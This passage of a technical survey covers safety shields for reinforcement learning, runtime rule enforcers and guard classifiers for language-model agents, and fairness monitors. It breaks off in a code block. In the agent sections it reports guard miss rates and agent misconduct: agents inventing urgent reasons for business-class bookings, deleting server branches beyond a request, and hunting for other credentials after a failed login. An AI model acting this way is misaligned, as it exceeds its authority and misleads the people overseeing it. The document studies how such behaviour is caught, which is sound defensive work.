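Gradually removing the shield largely avoided the dependence seen in the Snake players, because the agent experienced some consequences of its own mistakes while it still had help. Some violations remained, so this doesn't make the agent safe. Giving an agent the list of possible states without the shield wasn't enough either, because the list only summarises the past, while the shield also works out where each action could lead.

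### When perception makes mistakes

A list of possible states is of little use if a neural network interprets the sensor data and could mistake almost any state for another. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested the method of Carr and colleagues on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. The method blocked almost every run from the start because the states on the list required conflicting corrections, and it gives a state with a probability of 0.0001 the same weight as one with a probability of 0.49.

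Scarbro and Mangal use probabilities but allow for errors in them. They compare the network's outputs with labelled images and calculate a range for the probability of each mistake. While the system runs, the shield tracks a range of probabilities for every state. It permits an action only if the action's probability of being safe is at least β throughout that range.

Suppose the aircraft is either left or right of the centreline, and a certain correction is safe only if it is on the left. Before the next image, the probability of "left" is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now reports "left", which it does with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the aircraft is on the left and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is on the right. In the worst case, the updated probability of "left" is

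(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54.

In the best case it is 0.87. The shield allows the correction if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6.

The method's formal guarantee is weak. If every permitted action is safe with probability at least β and safe actions never lead out of the safe region, the aircraft stays safe for H steps with probability at least βᴴ. With β = 0.95 and H = 20, this lower bound is only 36 percent. The guarantee also holds only at the confidence level the engineers chose when they calculated the ranges.

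In the 20-step runway test, the setting with the fewest failures let the aircraft leave its permitted limits in 25.5 percent of runs. In another 21.5 percent, the shield eventually blocked every action. A simpler shield that used single estimates instead of ranges let the aircraft leave its limits in 35.5 percent of runs and blocked every action in 15.5 percent. In a cart-pole balancing task where the observations almost identify the state, 97 to 99 percent of runs finished safely with every shield. In these tests, the quality of the observations mattered more than the choice of shield.

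Another method uses *conformal prediction*, which replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) recommends it partly because earlier shields for partially observed systems cover only rules that must hold with certainty over an unlimited period. Scarbro and Mangal compared one such earlier shield with their own on a different set of simulated camera readings. The earlier shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs, compared with 32 percent for theirs. However, it blocked every action at some point in 85.5 percent of runs, compared with 46 percent for theirs. They add that the conformal method's guarantee may not hold if the deployed system visits states in different proportions from those in the original data.

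### When the probabilities are estimates

Even with perfect sensors, engineers seldom know the exact probability that a tyre will slip. Suppose they brake 100 times on a wet road and the tyres slip five times. The best estimate is 0.05, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.016 to 0.113. For the earlier car at speed 1 and a gap of 3, using the upper end of the interval instead of the best estimate raises the calculated risk of a crash from 0.000125 to 0.0014. With 500 slips in 10,000 tests, the upper end would give a risk of about 0.00016.

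*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds this uncertainty into the shield. It replaces each transition probability with an interval and calculates the risk as if an adversary chose the worst values within the intervals:

V(s) = min over actions a of [ max over permitted probabilities P of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ].

The agent divides its remaining risk among the possible next states, as in the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues from the previous section, but the average risk must now stay within the current limit even under the worst-case probabilities. The paper proves that every agent following these rules meets the safety threshold with the chosen confidence. It also proves that, under some technical conditions, the best such agent earns nearly as much reward as the best safe agent.

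The confidence level covers all the intervals at once, so each interval has to be wider than it would be alone. Also, no finite number of tests can prove that an event never happens. If the tyres don't slip in 100 tests, the interval for the probability of slipping still extends to 0.036. The engineers therefore have to know in advance which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

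In tests on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, the robust shields met the safety threshold at every sample size where the program could construct them. Shields based on single estimates often earned good rewards but frequently fell short of the threshold with small or moderate samples. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. Each measured safety rate comes from only 15 evaluation episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the tests.

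The guarantee covers errors caused by limited data, but not a road that has become icier since the tests, because the data no longer reflect the current probabilities. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones, so the samples in the experiments came from a simulator.

### When the dynamics are unknown

Without a model or data, a shield cannot guarantee that even the first action is safe, but it can still learn from accidents. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that builds a finite model from the agent's experience during training and regularly computes a new shield from it.

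The program starts with a tree of everything the agent has tried and merges situations that seem alike. If opening a valve once caused an overflow, the shield can block the same action in a similar situation the agent has never encountered. The standard merging algorithm treats two situations as alike unless the data contradict this. Early in training, when data are scarce, this makes many harmless actions look dangerous. Waga and colleagues therefore require a long stretch of matching experience before they merge two situations, and they allow any action the agent has not tried.

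Their shield significantly reduced undesired events during training but did not guarantee safety. Because it allows untried actions, the agent usually has to have each kind of accident once before the shield can prevent it. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, also note that the method assumes a deterministic environment. They instead learn a probabilistic model and compute δ-shields from it.

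*Adaptive shields* start with a partial model and re-estimate its probabilities as the agent explores. Tappler et al. describe a version that computes new shields at regular intervals. The updates correct a poor initial estimate, but until they do, the shield may allow actions that are too risky. Könighofer and colleagues describe a similar limitation in a method that measures disturbances such as wind while a physical system runs. The enforcer can intervene less when the disturbances are small, but a sudden increase makes the system temporarily unsafe. An enforcer that always assumed the strongest possible disturbance would avoid this problem but intervene more often.

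A shield can also encounter a situation that its model treats as impossible. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the behaviour of his delay-resilient shields is then undefined. Fulton and Platzer's method, which relies on a theorem prover, addresses this by checking at runtime whether the environment still behaves as the safety proof assumes. The agent may take only actions that the proof covers until the environment violates those assumptions, when it may choose freely because the proof no longer applies. Könighofer and colleagues report that training can then steer the agent back towards states that the model describes, which makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

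## Enforcing rules on language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, chooses each step of a task. It acts through *tool calls*, which are requests for other software to run a command, edit a file, book a flight or send a message. A tool call has no effect until that software executes it, so an enforcer can check it first.

However, most of what a classical shield needs is missing for language-model agents. The simplified car had three actions, but a coding agent can pass any program to a Python interpreter. Nobody can list the possible contents of the next web page or estimate how a customer will reply, so there is no reliable model of the environment. The rules often come from staff manuals and company policies written for readers with common sense. Most enforcers for these agents therefore check each tool call as the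 agent proposes it, instead of searching through a model of the future. They use a rule written in code, a second language model or a forecast based on earlier runs.

### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

In AgentSpec, the rule language by Wang and colleagues, every rule names an event that activates it, a condition to check and a response. Their introductory example asks the user to confirm a bank transfer if the recipient isn't a family member. The same parts can form a rule that requires confirmation before a coding agent deletes a file:

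```
rule @confirm_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes a Python program that contains the line `os.system("rm old_report.txt")`.

1. The call to the Python interpreter activates the rule before the program runs.
2. The function `is_destructive_cmd`, which a developer has written in ordinary code, searches the program for deletion commands. It finds `rm` and returns "true".
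3. AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user. The program runs only if the user agrees.

Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. Reconsidering is the weakest because it relies on the same model that proposed the action.

The rule depends on how well the function in step 2 detects deletions. If the function looks only for the letters "rm", it misses `os.remove("old_report.txt")`, which deletes the same file, and stops harmless programs that contain the word "format". A developer can add more commands to the search, but a program can also destroy a file's contents by overwriting them, so Schneider's warning about defining "send" also applies to "delete".

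Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 risky instructions to a coding agent. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules intercepted 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. In two categories, no rule fired because the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the share is 91 percent. The researchers judged 58 of the intercepted programs harmless, so about one interception in six was a false alarm. The agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the tests provide no evidence on how well a deletion rule works.

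In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous action, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without them, the agent carried out up to 79 percent of hazardous tasks, depending on the category. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Each check took one to three milliseconds, while an average run lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

People wrote these rules, 25 for the coding agent and 12 for the household agent. Wang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model that was current in early 2025, write rules from descriptions and examples. Its rules for the coding agent caught 87 percent of the risky code. For the household agent, 96 percent of the actions its rules blocked were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 percent of the hazards. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Others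 were too broad, such as one that o1 wrote from a vague instruction about unsafe pouring. It banned all pouring, so the agent could no longer water a plant.

### Rules about the order of steps

Many office rules concern sequences of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose customer-service agent must confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order. The paper's system, Agent-C, adds each proposed tool call to the trace and uses a logic solver to check whether the extended trace satisfies every rule. If it doesn't, the language model must generate a different call. A rule can also query the shop's database, for instance to require that the order belongs to the customer whose identity the agent has confirmed.

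In simulated retail and airline tasks, agents based on openly available models followed the rules 38 percent of the time without a guard, 74 percent with DynaGuard (a language model that judges the agent's output against a written policy), 82 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. Agent-C guarantees compliance by design, so its effect on task completion is more informative. With Agent-C, the share of tasks completed rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. A task counted as completed only if the agent had followed the rules, so steering the agent to a compliant alternative turned some failures into successes.

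An agent that only learns that its call was blocked may keep repeating it. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, present an enforcer that also suggests what to do next, and that starts from a manual in ordinary language. Their example is a travel policy with three rules:

- Check the distance before booking anything.
- Don't book flights for distances under 500 kilometres.
- Book business class only for an urgent reason and if no economy seat is available.

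Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and into constraints on details such as ticket class. A second model writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the results of applying the formal rules, and the models revise whatever doesn't match.

MENTOR then builds a game between the agent and its tools, much like the game used to compute a classical shield. Each state records only which requirements are still open, so nobody has to model the rest of the world. Solving the game shows which tool calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring the agent closer to finishing.

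Suppose an agent has to arrange a trip from Toronto to Chicago. It first tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the first rule and suggests checking the distance. The distance is 700 kilometres, so flights are allowed. The agent then tries to book business class, which MENTOR blocks because the request includes no urgent reason. Unguarded agents often invented one. An economy booking goes through. MENTOR also prevents the agent from ending the task until a booking is confirmed or the agent reaches a preset limit on calls. This turns the obligation to book into a condition for finishing, which an enforcer can check.

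Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. With MENTOR, the share for GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34 to 61 percent on airline tasks and from 21 to 40 percent on retail tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 55 to 64 percent on airline tasks and from 23 to 26 percent on retail tasks. MENTOR added negligible delay. Many failures remained, partly because an agent can follow every rule and still get the task wrong.

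The enforcer also still relies on language models. One translates the manual. Another converts requests and free-text tool results into the terms that the rules use, which costs up to 1.2 US cents per task. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the sample runs doesn't prove the translation correct. Compliance dropped with weaker translators.

Other systems get their rules differently. With *AgentLTL* (2026), developers write temporal rules directly in terms of tool calls, which avoids translation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) accepts hand-written or translated policies in Datalog, a logic language in which every check always reaches a verdict. *CaMeLoT* (2026) derives requirements from the user's request and checks the agent's whole plan against them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the strong guarantees of such systems depend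 on the policy being correct.

### Guard models that apply a written policy

A guard model needs less translation because it can read the policy, the agent's history and the proposed action as text. In the simplest version, a language model receives all three and outputs whether the action is allowed.

In *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), the language model GPT-4o extracts individual rules from policy documents, rewrites vague ones and groups them by the actions they concern. Human experts can correct the result. When the agent it supervises proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules, gathers evidence about whether their conditions hold and runs code to check each rule.

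A broken rule doesn't automatically block the action, because some of the extracted rules are wrong or unimportant. Each rule has a weight learned from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. ShieldAgent compares two cases, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't. The probability of each case is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules satisfied in it. The action is allowed if

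P(agent acts) − P(agent does not act) ≥ ε,

where the operator chooses ε.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a customer's review because it contains a phone number. One rule, with weight 2, forbids deletions that a manager hasn't confirmed. Another, with weight 1, requires the removal of personal data. Deleting the review satisfies only the second rule, and keeping it satisfies only the first. The probabilities are e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27 for deleting and 0.73 for keeping, a difference of −0.46. With ε = 0, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If the first rule's weight were 0.5, the difference would be +0.24, and the deletion would go ahead without the manager's confirmation. The weights reduce false alarms, but they also mean no single rule is certain to hold.

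Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of web agents, including about 3,100 unsafe runs produced by attacking the agents. ShieldAgent classified 90 to 92 percent of the runs correctly and raised false alarms on 4.8 percent of the safe ones. A plain GPT-4o guard, given the complete policy but no further structure, classified 73 to 76 percent correctly. ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds per run, about five times as long as the plain guard.

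ShieldAgent improved compliance less than these figures suggest when it supervised a live web agent and gave it feedback. Among successfully completed tasks, the share that complied with the policy rose from 23 to 51 percent on the software platform GitLab and from 68 to 81 percent on a map website. Recognising a violation in a recording is evidently easier than getting an agent to finish the same task without one.

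### Automatic approval in coding agents

The largest deployments of learned guards are in coding agents. These agents used to ask the user before running most commands, and users got into the habit of agreeing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a guard that replaces these requests in the company's coding agent. It handles actions in three ways:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as does anything the user has specifically permitted.
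- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review and reverse them.
- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier based on a language model.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. It examines the case again, reasoning step by step, only if its first decision is to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action is harmless. Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules about what to block, and customers can change them and specify which systems they trust.

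On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4 percent but also allowed some dangerous actions that the first had caught. Of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent exceeded the user's authorisation, the quick check missed 6.6 percent and the complete system missed 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the complete system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 8 and 30 percent.

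In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user.

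In August 2026 this guard became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, received an approval request for an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who had answered 50 or more requests rejected only about 5 percent.

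The experiment is good evidence that the guard does better than people who approve actions out of habit. It didn't compare the guard with careful review, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

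*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account on besthub.dev of a stress test from spring 2026, reports a far worse result. The guard let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81 percent. Some were of kinds that never reach the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70 percent of the unauthorised actions that did reach it. The test scenarios varied in potential damage and in the sensitivity of the systems. A second-hand report deserves less weight, but the gap between 17 and 81 percent suggests that a learned guard's error rate depends heavily on the cases used to measure it.

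OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar guard. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files and networks it can reach. A separate model reviews an action only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

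According to OpenAI's documentation for this feature, *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, both of which Anthropic withholds. These can help a reviewer check, for example, whether the agent looked up the name of the job it is trying to cancel or made it up, but they can also contain misleading arguments or planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

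### Predicting violations from past runs

Explicit rules and guard models both usually react to the current action, which may be too late if the danger builds up gradually. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025) consider a household agent that mustn't leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Switching on the stove and fetching a parcel from the door are each harmless alone, but together they can lead to a violation.

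Experts define the unsafe states and a few true-or-false features, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen". ProbGuard records past runs, counts how often each combination of features followed each other one and converts the counts into transition probabilities. The probability of staying safe from state s is then

S(s) = Σ p(s, s′) · S(s′),

where p(s, s′) is the estimated probability of moving from s to s′, and S is 0 in an unsafe state. Unlike the equation for minimal risk, this one has no minimum over actions. It predicts what the agent will probably do, given its habits, rather than what it could do if it acted as safely as possible. If the agent later runs on a different language model, its habits may change and the old counts may mislead.

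ProbGuard intervenes when S falls below a threshold. If 43 of 50 earlier runs that passed through the current state stayed safe, the estimate S is 0.86, so a threshold of 0.9 triggers an intervention and one of 0.8 doesn't. ProbGuard can halt the agent or add a warning to its instructions. The agent may ignore a warning, so only halting is enforcement in the strict sense.

The ProbGuard researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with 30 past runs for each task:

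| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, halting the agent prevented nearly all violations, but it also kept the agent from finishing more than four fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Warning the agent prevented about two thirds of the violations and still let it finish most of the tasks.

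The same method gave early warnings of traffic violations and collisions in a driving simulator. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe runs and warned up to 15.8 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. Higher thresholds produced earlier warnings, but the monitor also raised an alarm on 75 percent of the safe runs at 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came from a setting that couldn't distinguish safe runs from dangerous ones.

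With the probabilities computed in advance, a check took less than 50 milliseconds in the household tests and about 100 milliseconds in the driving tests. Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. The researchers calculate that estimating the risk in the driving tests to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, would take between 185 and 1,016 runs. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the chosen features capture everything about the past that matters.

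### Certainty and coverage

In one of the incidents on which Anthropic based its guard, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule that requires confirmation before any deletion on the server would always stop this command, whatever the agent's reasons. It would also interrupt a user who had already listed the branches to delete by name. Preventing another incident, in which an agent that couldn't log in began searching the computer for other credentials, would require a separate rule.

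A guard model can recognise that both incidents went beyond the request, and it can allow the explicitly requested deletion. But it will sometimes misjudge a command, and nobody can determine in advance which ones.

A program that checks a rule before every tool call gives the same answer however the agent arrived at the call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that safety is a matter of probability for agents whose behaviour is partly random. That is true of predictions about what an agent will do, but not of these checks. Randomness enters the enforcer only where a language model has to interpret something, such as whether a customer's reason is urgent.

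Developers can therefore use fixed rules for actions that are both irreversible and easy to identify from the tool call, and leave questions of intent to a guard model. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a combination, in which fixed network rules allow expected destinations and block unwanted ones, and only unfamiliar destinations require approval. If a fixed prohibition is checked first, a mistake by the guard model can't override it. But a broad fixed permission checked first weakens the protection. Many users of Claude Code, for example, had allowed every command that starts the Python interpreter, and auto mode suspends such permissions because they would let almost any action bypass the classifier.

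## Measuring fairness while decisions are being made

An enforcer can judge a tool call from that call and the steps before it, but it can't tell from a single rejected loan application whether a bank treats two groups equally. It has to compare the groups' approval rates over many decisions. These must be decisions the bank actually made, because a classifier that is fair on average can still produce a biased sequence of decisions.

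### Fair on average, biased in every run

Chance is one reason a measured difference between groups can exceed the permitted limit. With ten applicants per group, the classifier in the first section exceeded the limit in 26 percent of runs, even though it ignored group membership. Including more applicants in each group solves this problem.

Another cause of unfair runs persists however many people apply. *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, by Henzinger and colleagues, illustrates it with two biased coins, and the same can happen at a bank. Suppose a bank has two classifiers, one that accepts 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B, and another that does the reverse. The bank picks one at random and uses it for every applicant. Before the pick, every applicant has a 50 percent chance of a loan, so the procedure is fair on average. But every possible run has a gap of 80 percentage points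 between the groups' acceptance rates, in one direction or the other. If the bank picked a classifier afresh for each applicant, the gap would shrink towards zero as more people applied. Both procedures have the same average over all possible runs, but the record of a single run soon shows which one the bank is using.

### Fairness as a running count

The two most common measures compare acceptance rates. *Demographic parity* compares the rates of all applicants:

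(accepted from A ÷ applicants from A) − (accepted from B ÷ applicants from B).

*Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison among only those applicants who truly qualify, which for a loan means those who would repay. After 400 decisions, a bank's record might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Accepted | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| Applicants who would repay | 150 | 110 |
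| Accepted among them | 108 (72%) | 77 (70%) |

The gap is 0.15 for demographic parity and 0.02 for equal opportunity. If the rule allows a gap of up to 0.1, the bank violates it under demographic parity but not under equal opportunity. The monitor needs only four counters for either measure.

The measures require different evidence. The bank knows an applicant's group and its own decision at once, but it learns about repayment much later, and only for applicants it accepted. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the classical studies assume the true outcome becomes known whatever the bank decides.

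A gap in demographic parity can also arise without unequal treatment. Suppose one university department accepts 60 percent of its applicants and a second accepts 20 percent, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 20 to the second, while 20 of 100 women apply to the first and 80 to the second, the university accepts 52 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women. *Conditional statistical parity* avoids this gap by comparing only people who applied to the same department. Somebody has to decide in advance which factors, such as department, are legitimate grounds for grouping people.

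### Outcomes, probabilities and the current rule

Cano and colleagues distinguish three things that a fairness rule can refer to. They model each decision as a coin toss whose probability of heads may change over time. At step t, this probability is pₜ, and the outcome xₜ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

- *Outcome fairness* concerns the average outcome, (x₁ + … + xₜ)/t.
- *Bias fairness* concerns the average probability, (p₁ + … + pₜ)/t.
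- *Current fairness* concerns only the latest probability, pₜ.

Suppose the bank's classifier accepts members of group B with probability 0.4. After 300 of them have applied, the bank retrains it, and the probability rises to 0.6 for the next 100. The bank might have accepted 186 of these 400 applicants. The average outcome is then 0.465, the average probability is 0.45 and the current probability is 0.6. Comparing each number with its counterpart for group A can give three different verdicts on fairness. A regulator assessing last year's loans needs the average outcome, while someone about to apply cares about the current probability.

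A monitor can compute the first number exactly because it observes every decision. The other two depend on hidden probabilities, so the monitor has to estimate them.

### From a count to an interval

A *fairness monitor* for hidden probabilities is a program that reads each decision and then outputs an interval that contains the true value with a stated confidence. The simplest case is a classifier whose probabilities never change and whose applicants arrive independently.

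For demographic parity, Henzinger and colleagues pair the first applicant from A with the first from B, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair yields 1 if the bank accepted only the applicant from A, −1 if it accepted only the one from B, and 0 otherwise. The average over n pairs estimates the gap, and a standard inequality bounds the error:

ε = √(2 · ln(2/δ) / n),

where δ is the permitted probability of error. The bank has 200 pairs, so with δ = 0.05 the error is at most √(2 × 3.69/200) = 0.19. The gap in the underlying probabilities is therefore 0.15 ± 0.19, or between −0.04 and 0.34. After 400 decisions, the monitor can't yet rule out that the classifier treats both groups alike.

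The interval halves each time the number of pairs quadruples. If the observed gap stays at 0.15, the monitor can exclude zero after 328 pairs, but it needs almost 3,000 to establish that the gap exceeds 0.1. Pairs accumulate only as fast as applicants from the smaller group arrive, so if one applicant in ten belongs to B, 200 pairs take about 2,000 applications.

These intervals are conservative. They are wider than the usual textbook approximation, which would give ± 0.10 for the same 400 decisions but is reliable only for large samples. The monitor's bound holds for any number of pairs and any acceptance rates. Pairing also gives narrower intervals than an earlier method by Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, which computes an interval for each rate and then subtracts one from the other. That method would give ± 0.21 here, and its disadvantage grows with the number of rates in the formula.

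The same monitor can also forecast acceptance rates. After 200 applicants from group B, it estimates their acceptance probability at 0.45 ± 0.10. If the bank expects another 100 before the end of the year, the expected acceptance rate for all 300 is 0.45 ± 0.03. The margin is narrower because 200 of the 300 decisions are already known.

### Right at each moment or at all moments

A 95 percent guarantee can mean two things for a monitor that updates its interval after every decision. A *pointwise sound* monitor has at least a 95 percent chance of being right at any given moment. A *uniformly sound* monitor has at least a 95 percent chance of being right throughout the entire run.

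In an endless run, a pointwise sound monitor of the kind above will almost surely be wrong at some point. Henzinger and colleagues prove this with a fair coin that scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails:

1. The true average is 0. With δ = 0.05, the monitor's interval misses it whenever the total score after t tosses is further from zero than √(2t · ln 40), or about 2.7 · √t.
2. A classical theorem, the law of the iterated logarithm, describes how far such a total strays. In an endless run, it comes close to √(2t · ln ln t) again and again.
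3. The term ln ln t grows very slowly, but without limit, so it eventually exceeds ln 40. From then on, the total's largest excursions leave the monitor's band.

If the bank acts on the first alarm, its chance of acting on a false one can exceed 5 percent, because the 5 percent limit applies to each moment separately and the monitor can raise an alarm after every decision. A pointwise guarantee is enough for someone who reads the monitor on a date fixed in advance, such as the end of a quarter.

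Uniform soundness requires wider intervals. With the formulas of Henzinger and colleagues, an observed gap of 0.15 produces these:

| Applicants per group | Pointwise sound | Uniformly sound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.23 to 0.53 | −0.65 to 0.95 |
| 200 | −0.04 to 0.34 | −0.26 to 0.56 |
| 800 | 0.05 to 0.25 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| 3,200 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.26 |

The uniformly sound monitor needs almost five times as many applicants to match the pointwise interval at 200 applicants per group. It divides time into blocks of increasing length and gives each block one share of the permitted 5 percent chance of error. A cruder method that gave each moment its own small share would waste most of that 5 percent, because the records at neighbouring moments are nearly identical.

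### Why monitoring the long run requires assumptions

If a system can change arbitrarily, no monitor can give useful information about its long-run acceptance rate. Cano and colleagues show this with a family of systems. One rejects everyone forever, so its long-run rate is 0. For every number k, another rejects the first k applicants and accepts everyone after that, so its long-run rate is 1.

Suppose the monitor has seen 1,000 rejections. They could come from the first system or from any system with k of at least 1,000. An interval that is correct for all these systems must contain both 0 and 1, so it gives the bank no information. Waiting for a million rejections doesn't help, because k could be larger still.

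The long-run acceptance rate may not exist. If a bank accepts one applicant, rejects the next two, accepts the next four, rejects the next eight and so on, its running acceptance rate swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

Assuming that the classifier never changes removes the difficulty but can mislead. Suppose the bank from the opening example occasionally switches between its two classifiers, and both groups do equally well in the long run. After thousands of decisions from the same classifier, a monitor that assumes the classifier is fixed reports with high confidence that the bank is permanently biased.

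### Systems with states

A weaker assumption is that the system is a *Markov chain*, which is an MDP without a choice of actions. In a lending model, the states could be "applicant from A", "loan granted" and "loan repaid". If the monitor can observe the state, it only has to count how often each state follows another. This works as long as the chain keeps returning to every state. In tests, the monitor stored no more than 46 numbers.

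Often the monitor can't observe the state, for instance because the bank keeps credit scores secret. It must then also assume that the system has run long enough to settle into a steady pattern, and that its *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps until its starting state no longer matters, is at most τ, a limit someone must supply. For a single rate, the monitor then needs 9τ times as many observations as for a fixed classifier. The extra observations prevent the premature verdict about the bank that switches classifiers.

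The guarantee can require too much data to be useful. For a lending model with 171 hidden states, Henzinger and colleagues could establish only that the mixing time was below about 170,600 steps. After 700 million steps, the monitor's estimate had nearly converged on the true value, but its interval still covered every possible gap from −1 to 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 for demographic parity would take about a trillion observations, and no bank has that many applicants. In a small test system whose mixing time they knew precisely, using that value instead of a cautious upper limit made the intervals about five times narrower.

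### Populations that change in response

A bank's decisions can also change the people it decides about. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that gives eligible applicants from both groups the same chance of a loan. If one group has lower credit scores, this policy may cause the bank to lend to more of that group's riskier members. Many of them default, their scores fall, and the gap between the groups widens. A monitor that checks for equal opportunity would report no problem while this happens.

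The monitor in that paper tracks the gap in average credit scores instead. It assumes *additive change*, meaning that every event shifts a group's average by a known amount. If a repayment raises a person's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, then in a group of 1,000 people, 300 repayments and 500 defaults lower the average by 0.2 points. The monitor doesn't know the starting average, so it proceeds as follows:

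1. It takes each applicant's score and subtracts the change that had accumulated by then. This turns every score, early or late, into evidence about the starting average.
2. It averages the results to estimate the starting average.
3. It adds the total change so far to obtain the current average.

The monitor makes no assumptions about the bank's policy or about who will repay. It produced tight estimates in simulations of lending and of inspectors whose attention affects how many incidents occur. However, the amount it treats as known must be correct. If a default actually takes away three points rather than one, the estimate drifts away from the true value, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

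### Writing a monitor in RTLola

Most of these monitors exist as research prototypes for particular formulas. *RTLola* is a general language for monitors, which engineers have used for unmanned aircraft and computer networks. A specification defines *input streams* of data, computes *output streams* from them and sets *triggers*, conditions that raise an alarm. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, applied it to fairness, but even half of one fairness rule took 30 lines. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, add operators for probabilities to the language and a graphical interface that plots the rates as they develop. Demographic parity now takes three lines:

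```
input accepted : Bool
input group_a : Bool
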